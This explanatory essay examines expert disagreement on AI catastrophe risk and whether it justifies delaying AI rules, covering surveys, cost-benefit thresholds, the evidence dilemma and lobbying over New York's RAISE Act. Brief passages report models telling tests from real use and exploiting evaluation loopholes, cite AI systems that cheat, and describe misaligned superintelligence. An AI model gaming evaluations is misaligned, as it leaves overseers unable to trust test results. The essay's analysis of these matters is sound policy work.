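# Expert disagreement about AI risk and delay in policy

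## What experts disagree about and how it could delay policy

Researchers, forecasters and policy specialists disagree widely about how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause very large-scale harm, when that might happen, and what governments should do about it. They mostly disagree about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them. Published estimates of the chance that AI leads to catastrophe range from below 0.01% to 99.9%, and some officials and lobbyists cite that range as a reason to delay binding rules.

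According to the claim that expert disagreement delays policy, officials who learn that experts disagree demand more proof before they will back a rule. They therefore postpone the rule, but don't reject it for good.

Any step in this chain can fail. Experts may differ less than their numbers suggest, if part of the gap comes from how survey questions are worded. Officials may hear of the dispute only from people with a stake in it, or may form a view before researchers settle theirs. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) offers some support for the last of these. It reports a survey of national security professionals in which a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The sample was small, with 111 people according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers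 Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the work.

A wide range of expert estimates does not necessarily lead policymakers to demand more proof. A legislator who hears that the risk is "somewhere between nothing and 20%" need not conclude that it is small. A rule can also stall because of its cost or rivalry with another country, and policymakers can then publicly cite the scientific dispute as a reason for a delay that would have happened anyway.

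### Four kinds of disagreement

People who say that experts disagree about AI risk usually mean the **probability of catastrophe**. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, though the exact definition varies by study. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of under 0.01% from Yann LeCun and 20% from Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of neural networks, and 99.9% from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody can control a superintelligent system. The list draws partly on Wikipedia and a campaign group, and the people on it meant different things by "doom", so it is better evidence of the range of views than of anyone's exact position. Estimates still differ widely when people use the same definition. In the 2023 project behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*,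 the median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in a concerned group and 0.12% in a skeptical group.

Experts also disagree about the **date of powerful AI**. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) for all of them as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. The poll was small, but the researchers disagreed about whether AGI already existed even though they had the same definition and the same systems to judge.

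Experts also disagree about the **causal model**, the account of how AI would or would not lead to harm, including whether systems will come to pursue their own goals and whether society will adapt in time. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) disagreed about the effect of smaller disasters. Some expected these to lead to protective mandates before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more skeptical than staff at frontier companies that automating AI research would set off explosive growth. Yet 20 of the 25 named this automation among the most severe and urgent risks, so researchers can doubt that it would cause explosive growth and still worry about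 its consequences.

People can also agree on all of this and still disagree about **which measures are worth taking**. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, asked which global pace of AI development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. The Hungarian business publication Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. In the same survey, 51% put the chance of extinction or a comparably bad outcome at 10% or more. If the two questions drew similar respondents, at least one in six gave a chance that high but did not choose a slower pace. Respondents agreed far more about safety research, and 72% wanted more of it.

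This matters for the claim that expert disagreement delays policy, because experts may disagree about one of these questions but agree on the rule under debate, or their disagreement may be irrelevant to it. A legislature would find little division among researchers over funding safety research, but a great deal over slowing development.

### Where the arguments part ways

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to locate the dispute more exactly. They used language models to break down guests' opinions about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview series whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They split each opinion into a conclusion and its supporting premises, and sorted the premises into five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs and evaluations (claims about what is desirable). They then paired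 optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic and used the models to mark where the two contradicted each other. A contradiction counted as a "root" if it would remain after the speakers had settled the others.

In the version revised in September 2026, causal beliefs made up 40% of the roots of disagreement about existential risk, forecasts 26%, and evaluations 11%. Facts made up 39% of the guests' premises but only 19% of the roots, while forecasts made up only 11% of the premises. Guests spent much of their time on facts that their opponents would have accepted.

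LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether AI capability will increase gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether a population of well-behaved AI systems could make a failure recoverable, and whether the historical pattern of countermeasures following threats applies to failures that nobody can undo. LeCun argues that an AI system built to manipulate people will have to get past each person's own AI assistant, which will work like a spam filter, and that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy argues that permanently controlling a superintelligence would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure.

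Across all the interviews, the most common mechanism in pessimistic arguments was a misaligned superintelligence whose goals leave no place for humans (14 arguments from 12 speakers). Optimistic replies included the claims that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to do harm because it is designed rather than evolved. Whether AI systems will pursue their own goals is therefore one of the main points of disagreement.

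This finding has limitations. Language models extracted and classified the arguments, and two human coders checked the extracted arguments for a sample of thirty speakers. The speakers were all guests of one host, so they are not a representative sample of the field. Speakers also tend to leave their values unstated. The models had to infer 42.5% of the evaluative premises from context, and any they missed would make values look less important than they are. Koçak and colleagues respond that the 2023 adversarial collaboration, which gave participants months to make unstated values explicit, also traced the dispute to causal models and forecasts.

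Another limit is that whether AI could destroy humanity is a different question from whether a particular law is worth having. When the same method compared Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with the investor Ray Dalio on jobs, the two agreed that AI would eliminate jobs, but one of their root disagreements was whether the transition called for urgent policy action even if it was beneficial on average. Koçak and colleagues class that as a disagreement of values. This is only one pair, and such disagreements were only 7% of the roots in the whole employment debate. But it suggests that values may matter more when people discuss what to give up to prevent harm than when they forecast it.

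If experts disagree mostly about causes and predictions, evidence could in principle narrow the dispute. That makes the case for waiting stronger than it would be if they disagreed only about values, at least where the evidence can arrive before the harm does.

### How far apart the estimates were in 2026

Current numbers come mainly from three projects, which chose their experts in very different ways. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel that includes domain experts and superforecasters. The domain experts are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, chosen for their knowledge of the subject regardless of their forecasting record. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they earned the label mostly in geopolitical tournaments. Success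 in those tournaments is evidence of skill, but nobody has shown that the skill carries over to questions about the year 2100.

AI Impacts surveyed a broader group. In December 2024 it wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues the year before, and about a tenth replied. Portfolio repeats AI Impacts' warning that staff at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues. The results did not come out until September 2026, so the responses predate nearly two years of rapid progress.

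*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an MIT-led study, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The 272 participants went through three rounds in late 2025. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they included academics, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes and risk practitioners from large companies. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design.

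| Source | Outcome | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median expert: 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Median expert 62%, median superforecaster 70% |
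| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause, for example, over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale intangible harm | 2030 | Mean 21.5% under business as usual, 12% with pragmatic mitigations |

The MIT-led figures look the most alarming, but they rest on the most lenient definition. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. Of the 24 risks in the study, five stayed above 10% even with "pragmatic mitigations": three at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two at 11% (inequality and unemployment, and power centralization). All 24 stayed at 5% or more. These are not estimates of existential catastrophe, and adding them up would be a mistake, because Saeri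 and colleagues never asked for a joint probability and expect the outcomes to be correlated. They described the mitigations only as practical and cost-effective efforts by organizations and governments, so each expert could picture a different set of measures. The drop from 21.5% to 12% therefore does not measure what any actual law would achieve.

The study's estimates are high even allowing for the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a one-in-four chance that a harm event of the smaller kind, if it came by 2050, would come by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62% chance of such an event by 2050 gives roughly 15%, which is less than the MIT-led panel gave to a single risk in a shorter time. Some of the gap arises because Saeri and colleagues report means, which a minority of very high answers pulls upward (the AI Impacts mean is nearly double its median). Their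 experts also rated only the risks in which they specialized, and specialists may tend to consider their own subject grave.

The comparison within the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is more useful for policy. Superforecasters were slightly more worried than domain experts about the smaller event, whereas the institute's 2022 tournament had found large disagreements between such groups about threats to humanity as a whole. Disagreement therefore seems to grow with the severity of the outcome, so the spread in extinction estimates is a poor argument against a rule on $100 billion accidents.

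Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive also adds to disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is. The median expert's estimate for the larger catastrophe was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, so two people who agree on how AI could cause a catastrophe can give very different probabilities because one expects powerful AI sooner.

Experts and superforecasters give similar dates for the arrival of AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Together, the experts' two answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. A system counts as AGI only if it is commercially available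 and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

The question is also about what panelists will say, which is not quite the same as what will be true. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report on the panel after a critic pointed out an error in how it had handled a question of this type, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. In the panel's early surveys, differences between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in forecasts, which leaves a great deal of uncertainty within each expert's own views.

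### How much of the spread comes from the questions

AI Impacts has the clearest evidence that the wording of a question affects experts' forecasts. Its survey respondents gave an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2042. When it asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. The two dates should be close, since machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every job. AI Impacts does not know quite why they are 56 years apart.

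Estimates of risk also varied with the wording of the question in the previous round, the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Across several phrasings, the mean probability given for outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 9% to 19.4%. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio cites, only 3% named existential risk in a free-response question about their main concern. These results are compatible because a person can think a disaster is 10% likely and still worry more, day to day, about something else.

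Who answers a survey can affect the results more than how the questions are worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that adapted one of the 2023 questions. The researchers' median answer in 2023 had been 5%, while the median audience member at Harvard, answering before the event began, chose the 40% to 60% range. The audience had chosen to attend an evening event on the subject, but they also answered more than two years later and saw a slightly altered question, so the tenfold difference can't be attributed to selection alone. Wording changed the 2023 means by a factor of about two. The concerned and skeptical groups that year differed by more than a hundredfold despite using a shared definition, which is far too large a gap for wording to explain.

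## When disagreement is a good reason to wait

Whether a legislature should wait to pass a rule depends on what the rule would cost, how much harm it would prevent, and how much of that harm it could still prevent if passed later. A hundredfold gap between expert estimates of AI risk does not settle the question. Officials can compare postponing the rule with acting now as they would any other pair of options.

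### When the dispute changes the decision

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, L the loss it would cause, r the share of that loss a measure would prevent, and c the cost of the measure. The measure is worth adopting if p × r × L is greater than c, which means p must exceed the threshold p* = c/(rL). A dispute about p affects this decision only if p* lies between the rival estimates. If both estimates are on the same side of p*, the two camps should vote the same way, even if their estimates are far apart.

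Suppose, using invented costs and benefits, that L is 1,000 and r is 0.1. The median estimates in the 2023 adversarial collaboration were 0.12% for the skeptical group and 20% for the concerned group. If the measure costs 1, the threshold is 1%, and only the concerned group should support it. If it costs 0.1, the threshold is 0.1%, just below the skeptics' estimate, and both groups should support it. Anyone who cites the disagreement as a reason to defer a low-cost rule therefore has to show that the threshold falls between the two estimates.

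Real thresholds depend on how much a society would pay to avoid deaths. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from a value of $100,000 per person for avoiding a 1% risk of death, or about $10 million per life. At that value, a measure that cost $1,000 per person and prevented a tenth of the deaths would have a threshold of 0.1%, so even the skeptics should back it. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of his scenarios, even when he gives no weight to future generations, though the answer depends on how well the spending works.

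People can dispute the threshold as well as the probability. In slides from November 2025, Jones asked what one-time chance of killing everyone a society should accept in return for much faster growth. The answer was 33% under one standard assumption about how people value extra income (logarithmic utility), but 2% or less when he assumed more aversion to risk. The concerned group's forecast of 20% lies between those thresholds, so both groups would accept the gamble at 33%, but only the skeptics would at 2%. The threshold can also be very low. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner gives up a substantial share of consumption to remove an extinction risk that looks almost negligible, especially if the planner discounts the future little and AI brings fast growth.

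### What waiting has to buy

Suppose an official can also wait, and gives each group an even chance of being right. The official's average estimate is then 10.06%. If the measure costs 1, acting now is worth 10.06 − 1 = 9.06.

The official can instead wait until everyone knows which group is right. If the skeptics are right, the official drops the measure and gains and loses nothing. If the concerned group is right, the official adopts the measure late. By then it has lost a share d of its effectiveness, so it is worth 20(1 − d) − 1. Each outcome has a 50% chance, so waiting is worth 9.5 − 10d. Waiting beats acting now only if d is below 4.4%.

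The limit is so low because the two possible mistakes differ greatly in size. If the skeptics are right, acting now wastes 0.88, the cost of 1 minus a benefit of 0.12. If the concerned group is right, delay loses 20d. The value of information, meaning how much an official can expect learning to improve the decision, is half of 0.88, or 0.44. The expected gain from waiting can't exceed that, and in this example the expected loss is already larger if delay makes the measure a twentieth less effective.

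| Cost of the measure | Threshold | Who should support it | Value of acting now | Waiting beats acting now if d is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | Both groups | 9.96 | No value of d |
| 1 | 1% | Concerned group only | 9.06 | 4.4% |
| 10 | 10% | Concerned group only | 0.06 | 49.4% |
| 30 | 30% | Neither group | −19.94 | Neither group would act, now or later |

Waiting makes much more sense for expensive measures. If the measure costs 10, waiting is still the better choice even when delay destroys almost half its effectiveness. Waiting also makes more sense for an official who leans toward the skeptics. An official who thinks the skeptics are nine times as likely to be right can accept losing about 40% of the measure's effectiveness, even if it costs only 1.

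How much a delay weakens a policy depends on the risk. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrasts job loss with misuse. Companies have to build products, reorganize work and deal with regulators before AI can displace many workers, which gives governments time. An attacker doesn't have to do any of this. Delay could therefore weaken a rule on cyberattacks much more than it weakens labor policy.

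Climate economists have studied the same trade-off for measures that governments can adopt in larger or smaller amounts. In an exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a planner decides how far to cut emissions without knowing how strongly the climate responds to them. The benefit of waiting is proportional to how much research reduces this uncertainty, measured as variance, in the meantime. A penalty for irreversible damage counts against waiting and can outweigh the benefit. Waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favor early action. Great uncertainty is therefore a reason to wait only if research is about to reduce it.

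### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that waiting always reveals who is right. Suppose instead that the evidence has only a one-in-ten chance of settling the matter, and that otherwise the official adopts the measure late and still unsure. For the measure that costs 1, waiting is then better only if delay reduces its effectiveness by less than about 0.4%. This second assumption is probably closer to the actual situation, since the adversarial collaboration found no near-term question whose answer would close much of the gap.

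The case for waiting also assumes that a mistaken rule stays in force long enough to impose its full cost. If a legislature can repeal the rule after a tenth of its costs and benefits have accrued, the mistake is a tenth as large and the case for waiting shrinks by the same factor. If the rule is hard to repeal, or creates an agency and an industry that will defend it, the case for waiting grows. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, can therefore partly substitute for waiting.

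A measure can also make matters worse, in which case r is negative and a higher probability of catastrophe makes the measure less attractive. Inflated estimates can do damage too. *Dark Speculation* (2025) considers a regulator who greatly overestimates the chance or severity of a disaster and therefore bans or delays a useful technology.

Even when r is positive, nobody knows its size. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who wants to promise that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay under a ceiling and that no stage of AI development will arrive more than a year late. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. In Gan's main scenario, a company that devotes all its computing power to safety needs at least 17.2 months to make its final model safe enough,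 and has 30 months for all its work. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

Under one policy in the model, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops at the full-speed pace, so it reaches every stage late by the length of that first phase. Because computing power keeps growing, the company can match the full-speed pace with a smaller share of it, which leaves more for safety. If safety research is just productive enough for a version of this policy to keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator could count on the higher productivity that the scenario assumes, customers would lose only 4.1% under the version with the smallest loss. These numbers rest on the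 judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, not on data. But they illustrate that evidence about how well safety research works could be worth as much to a regulator as evidence about the danger.

Gan writes about delaying the technology, whereas deferral delays the rule, and "let's wait for more evidence" could mean either. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, in which scaling up a technology reveals its effects, from learning by waiting, in which time alone does. They assume that nobody can scale the technology back down, so restraint today keeps open the option of stopping later. They prove that a regulator who doesn't know what a company has learned, or how much it cares about harm to others, gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how fast the technology can grow and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. The company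 in their model is more willing to gamble than society is, so society gains if the company chooses to go slower than the cap.

If Koh and Sanguanmoo are right about irreversibility, postponing a rule while AI systems spread removes some of the options that waiting was supposed to preserve. But their proof does not settle the dispute between the two camps, because they assume that the company and the regulator start with the same estimate of how likely the technology is to be dangerous, and the experts disagree about that likelihood.

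### The evidence dilemma

Policy documents usually call this problem the evidence dilemma. Acting early risks a bad rule, while waiting for clear evidence risks acting too late. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which 96 experts wrote for governments, warned that early measures might be ineffective or unnecessary, and that waiting could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible if capabilities advanced suddenly. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), goes further on the risks of acting early, warning that early measures could be harmful and that governments could entrench ones that don't work.

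The argument doesn't show that the two errors are about equally bad, though the word "dilemma" suggests they are. In the worked example, one error leads to a loss of 0.88 and the other to a loss of up to 20. If the rule were expensive and permanent and the risk mild, the imbalance would be reversed. The dilemma fairly describes what officials face, but it doesn't establish which error they should prefer.

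In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's researchers start work now on some risks and leave others until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities. They accept that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but reject a policy of "observe and mitigate" for severe harms. Leaving some risks for later is easier to defend if capabilities grow smoothly, and the researchers argue that AI progress does not usually involve large jumps when computing power and other inputs rise steadily. Sudden leaps, a concern in the 2025 report, would leave much less time to act on a warning.

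Governments can also pass a rule now whose requirements take effect only when a test shows a dangerous capability. The 2025 report mentions such triggers as a way to reduce the dilemma, along with requirements that developers provide evidence of safety before they release a model. With a trigger, legislators who disagree about p can still agree on what evidence would justify action. But a trigger works only if the test detects the capability, and the 2026 edition reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A test could therefore miss a dangerous capability, and the requirements would never take effect.

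### Whether the probabilities can justify policy

This arithmetic needs a value for p. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argued in 2024 that no usable value exists. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers three ways a forecaster could persuade a doubter. The first is to use past cases. Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of millions of similar drivers, but there is no set of similar past events for human extinction by AI. The second is to use theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with counts of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable model of AI development and control. The third is personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

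Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't make these judgments reliable. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. That forecaster overestimates rare disasters, in some cases enormously. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that detecting the difference would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Someone can therefore have an excellent record on elections and wars and still be wrong by a factor of 10,000 about extinction.

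Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument about legitimacy that would still apply if forecasts were somewhat better. They hold that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject, especially when the burden falls unevenly, as it would in a ban on openly released models. In their view, only those who want restrictions must therefore justify their numbers. They want governments to choose policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The threshold p* for such policies is zero because their other benefits outweigh their harms, so governments can choose them without estimating the risk. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that governments should make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right.

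A staff member at the forecasting site Metaculus replied that policymakers will rely on beliefs about the future whether or not anyone writes them down as numbers. Words such as "negligible" mean different things to different readers, while numbers show where two people disagree. For example, one person might put the risk at one in a million and another at 10%. If an AI-enabled cyberattack then shut down the American power grid for a day, the first might raise their estimate to one in a thousand, while the second might barely change theirs, having expected something of the sort. The staff member also pointed to Metaculus forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% by February 11, about two weeks before the invasion.

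The Ukraine example is weaker than it looks, because wars have precedents and that question resolved within months. The reply is stronger against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That claim is also a forecast, and it has no better reference class than the forecasts they reject. If nobody can estimate p, nobody can show that it is too low to justify a given restriction. Their case for leaving AI development unrestricted therefore rests mostly on placing the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom. People who place it on the companies building AI will reach a different conclusion, even if they agree that nobody can estimate p.

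Ajeya Cotra, who worries about existential risk from AI, has more sympathy for the two skeptics than most people who share her concern do. Writing in Planned Obsolescence in 2026, she compares science to a court that excludes some good evidence under rules meant to prevent bias. Such rules make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. But she expects that loosening the link between science and policy would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than careful AI rules.

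She worries that AI moves too fast for this process. Her example is METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities. Its randomized trial showed that early-2025 AI tools slightly slowed experienced programmers. When its researchers tried to study late-2025 tools, the design broke down because participants did not want to risk having to work without AI. She still thinks scientists could agree on enough to support serious technical standards in time, since faster progress also gives them more to study.

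### Choosing by the worst case

The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) answers Narayanan and Kapoor in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. He argues that governments have long regulated pandemics, climate change and genetic modification without precise probabilities. When a technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, he says, they can use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. On this view, the worst outcome of a safety rule is some lost innovation, while having no rule could lead to extinction.

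The standard objection to precaution is that it can count against every option. A rule that slows AI might delay a medicine that would have saved millions, or let a more reckless country take the lead. If regulating could also end in catastrophe, the worst cases are equally bad and maximin no longer favors either option. In Jones's slides, even quite risk-averse people would accept a 25% chance of dying from AI if it also halved their risk of dying from everything else, which suggests how much the forgone benefits could matter.

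Tokson limits his rule to "nontrivial" risks, which keeps it from applying to every disaster anyone can imagine. But someone has to decide which risks are trivial, and the skeptical group would say that the risk from AI is close to trivial. To show that it isn't, Tokson relies on a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, however, the median answer to one version of the question was 5%. Maximin makes exact probabilities less necessary, but it still requires a rough estimate.

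Legal scholars are similarly divided. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes John McGinnis, who uses cost-benefit reasoning to find "an overwhelming case" against current regulation of AI for existential risks. Opponents of AI regulation often borrow Cass Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle, but the paper points out that Sunstein accepts a large margin of safety for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no such probability exists for AI, then AI is a case in which Sunstein would allow precaution.

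Tokson also disputes the claim that experts have no evidence on which to base their estimates. They can break the path to extinction into steps, look for precedents for each, and multiply the probabilities. Superhuman performance at chess and Go bears on whether AI will surpass people generally, systems that cheat or misbehave bear on whether it will share human goals, and the species that humans have wiped out bear on what might follow. This method makes estimates easier to criticize, but it also magnifies small differences. With three steps, someone who gives each about an 11% chance ends up near 0.12%, while someone who gives each about 58% ends up near 20%. A five- or sixfold difference at each step is enough to produce the whole gap between the skeptical and concerned groups.

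### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Lohn (2026) proposes that experts stop expressing their views as a single probability. He distinguishes randomness, such as which face of a die will come up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the faces, and argues that most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance.

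A six-sided die has a star on one side, blanks on two, and three sides you know nothing about. The evidence guarantees only one star, so your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the "plausibility" of rolling one is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 1/3. Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, plausibility is one minus the evidence against it, and the difference between them measures ignorance.

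Lohn applies this to the concerned and skeptical groups, using probabilities of catastrophe of 25% and 0.1%. Each expert's view is represented by three numbers that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The skeptics' numbers could be 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5, and the concerned group's 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998. Dividing the first number by the sum of the first two gives the original 0.1% and 25%. The probabilities differ by a factor of 250, although both groups see the same amount of evidence for catastrophe and would disagree only about how much evidence there is against it.

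Lohn invented those numbers to show what is mathematically possible. He thinks the groups' stated reasons suggest that they do differ in belief, but nobody has yet asked them. He recommends also asking any expert who gives a probability how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would help an official decide whether to wait, because research can reduce ignorance but will do less to change the views of two camps that have already weighed the same evidence differently.

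The method also has problems. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the standard rules combine the two views into a 32% belief in catastrophe. If they represent belief that no catastrophe will happen, the combined figure is only 3% or 4%, depending on the rule. Lohn acknowledges that this variety is an important shortcoming, and that experts have had less practice with these measures than with probabilities.

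Belief and plausibility also don't determine when to act. With Lohn's invented numbers, both groups have a belief of 0.05%, far below the 1% threshold in the earlier example, and plausibilities of about 50% and 99.9%, far above it. Whichever group gives the advice, an official who requires positive evidence of danger before acting would wait, and one who requires evidence of safety before waiting would act.

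## The argument from insufficient evidence in lobbying and official statements

Lobbyists and officials who want to postpone an AI rule often say that the evidence for it isn't good enough yet. They can mean that the risk is speculative, that the science of testing is too young to support a legal duty, that experts are divided, or that government should study the problem before legislating. Each claim depends on different facts, and some are reasons to oppose one rule but not others.

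The fullest record comes from New York, whose legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train AI models. These companies would have to write and follow safety protocols, report safety incidents and hold back any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Penalties could reach $30 million for repeat violations, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Trade associations and investors wrote to legislators before the vote, and several groups then asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill.

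### The risk is speculative

In May 2025, eight trade and advocacy groups and one individual wrote to New York's legislative leaders, calling an AI bill "premature" and contrasting its "speculative benefits" with harms that were "all too real". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that signed the letter, published it as *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. Transformer reports that the Chamber of Progress, another signatory, later told Governor Hochul that the bill lacked "any demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today".

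This argument succeeds only if the bill's expected benefit is smaller than its cost. The signatories accept that test, since they ask for an affirmative case that the benefits outweigh compliance costs and lost innovation. But they estimate neither the benefits nor the costs. They mention New York's 2,000 AI startups, few of which could have spent $100 million on training. The probability of a harm that has never happened can still be high enough to justify a cheap rule, as the skeptical group's 0.12% was in the earlier example.

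Beyond this bill, the signatories oppose any "prophylactic" regime for developers and ask New York to target specific misuse and enforce existing law instead. That would rule out every duty that applies to developers before harm occurs. This position is reasonable for fraud, where courts can compensate victims afterward, but much less reasonable for a catastrophe that kills a large share of those who could seek compensation.

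People make the same argument about harms that are already measurable. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research center, on the Trump administration's priorities. He called action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem" because there was no "massive evidence" of it. Anyone can check that claim against existing cases, but this isn't possible for a claim about a future catastrophe, so officials can learn much less about it from a lack of past cases.

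### Testing is too young

The early version of the RAISE Act also required annual audits by outside firms. On May 29, 2025, in a letter included in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025), New York venture capitalists objected that the supply of qualified AI auditors was "nascent at best". They expected bottlenecks and feared that an unproven industry would gain power over what companies could build. The Consumer Technology Association made the same point in its June 9 *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025), and added that there was no consensus on the standards auditors should apply.

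This version of the argument is the most specific and the easiest to verify. It justifies dropping an audit requirement if auditors will still be scarce when the requirement takes effect, or if a poor audit is worse than none because it gives a dangerous model a certificate. It doesn't count against requiring developers to publish safety protocols or report incidents, since neither needs an outside auditor.

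Waiting for an audit industry to appear before requiring audits is also circular, because few firms will train AI auditors while nobody has to hire them. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that legislators should therefore create the duty first and let regulators write the criteria. *AI Audits*, a memo comparing several laws and bills, describes two softer designs. An early draft of California's 2025 law postponed audits until 2030, and the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI asks companies to include any independent evaluations they have or explain why there are none. All three approaches answer the investors' complaint without waiting for the industry to develop first.

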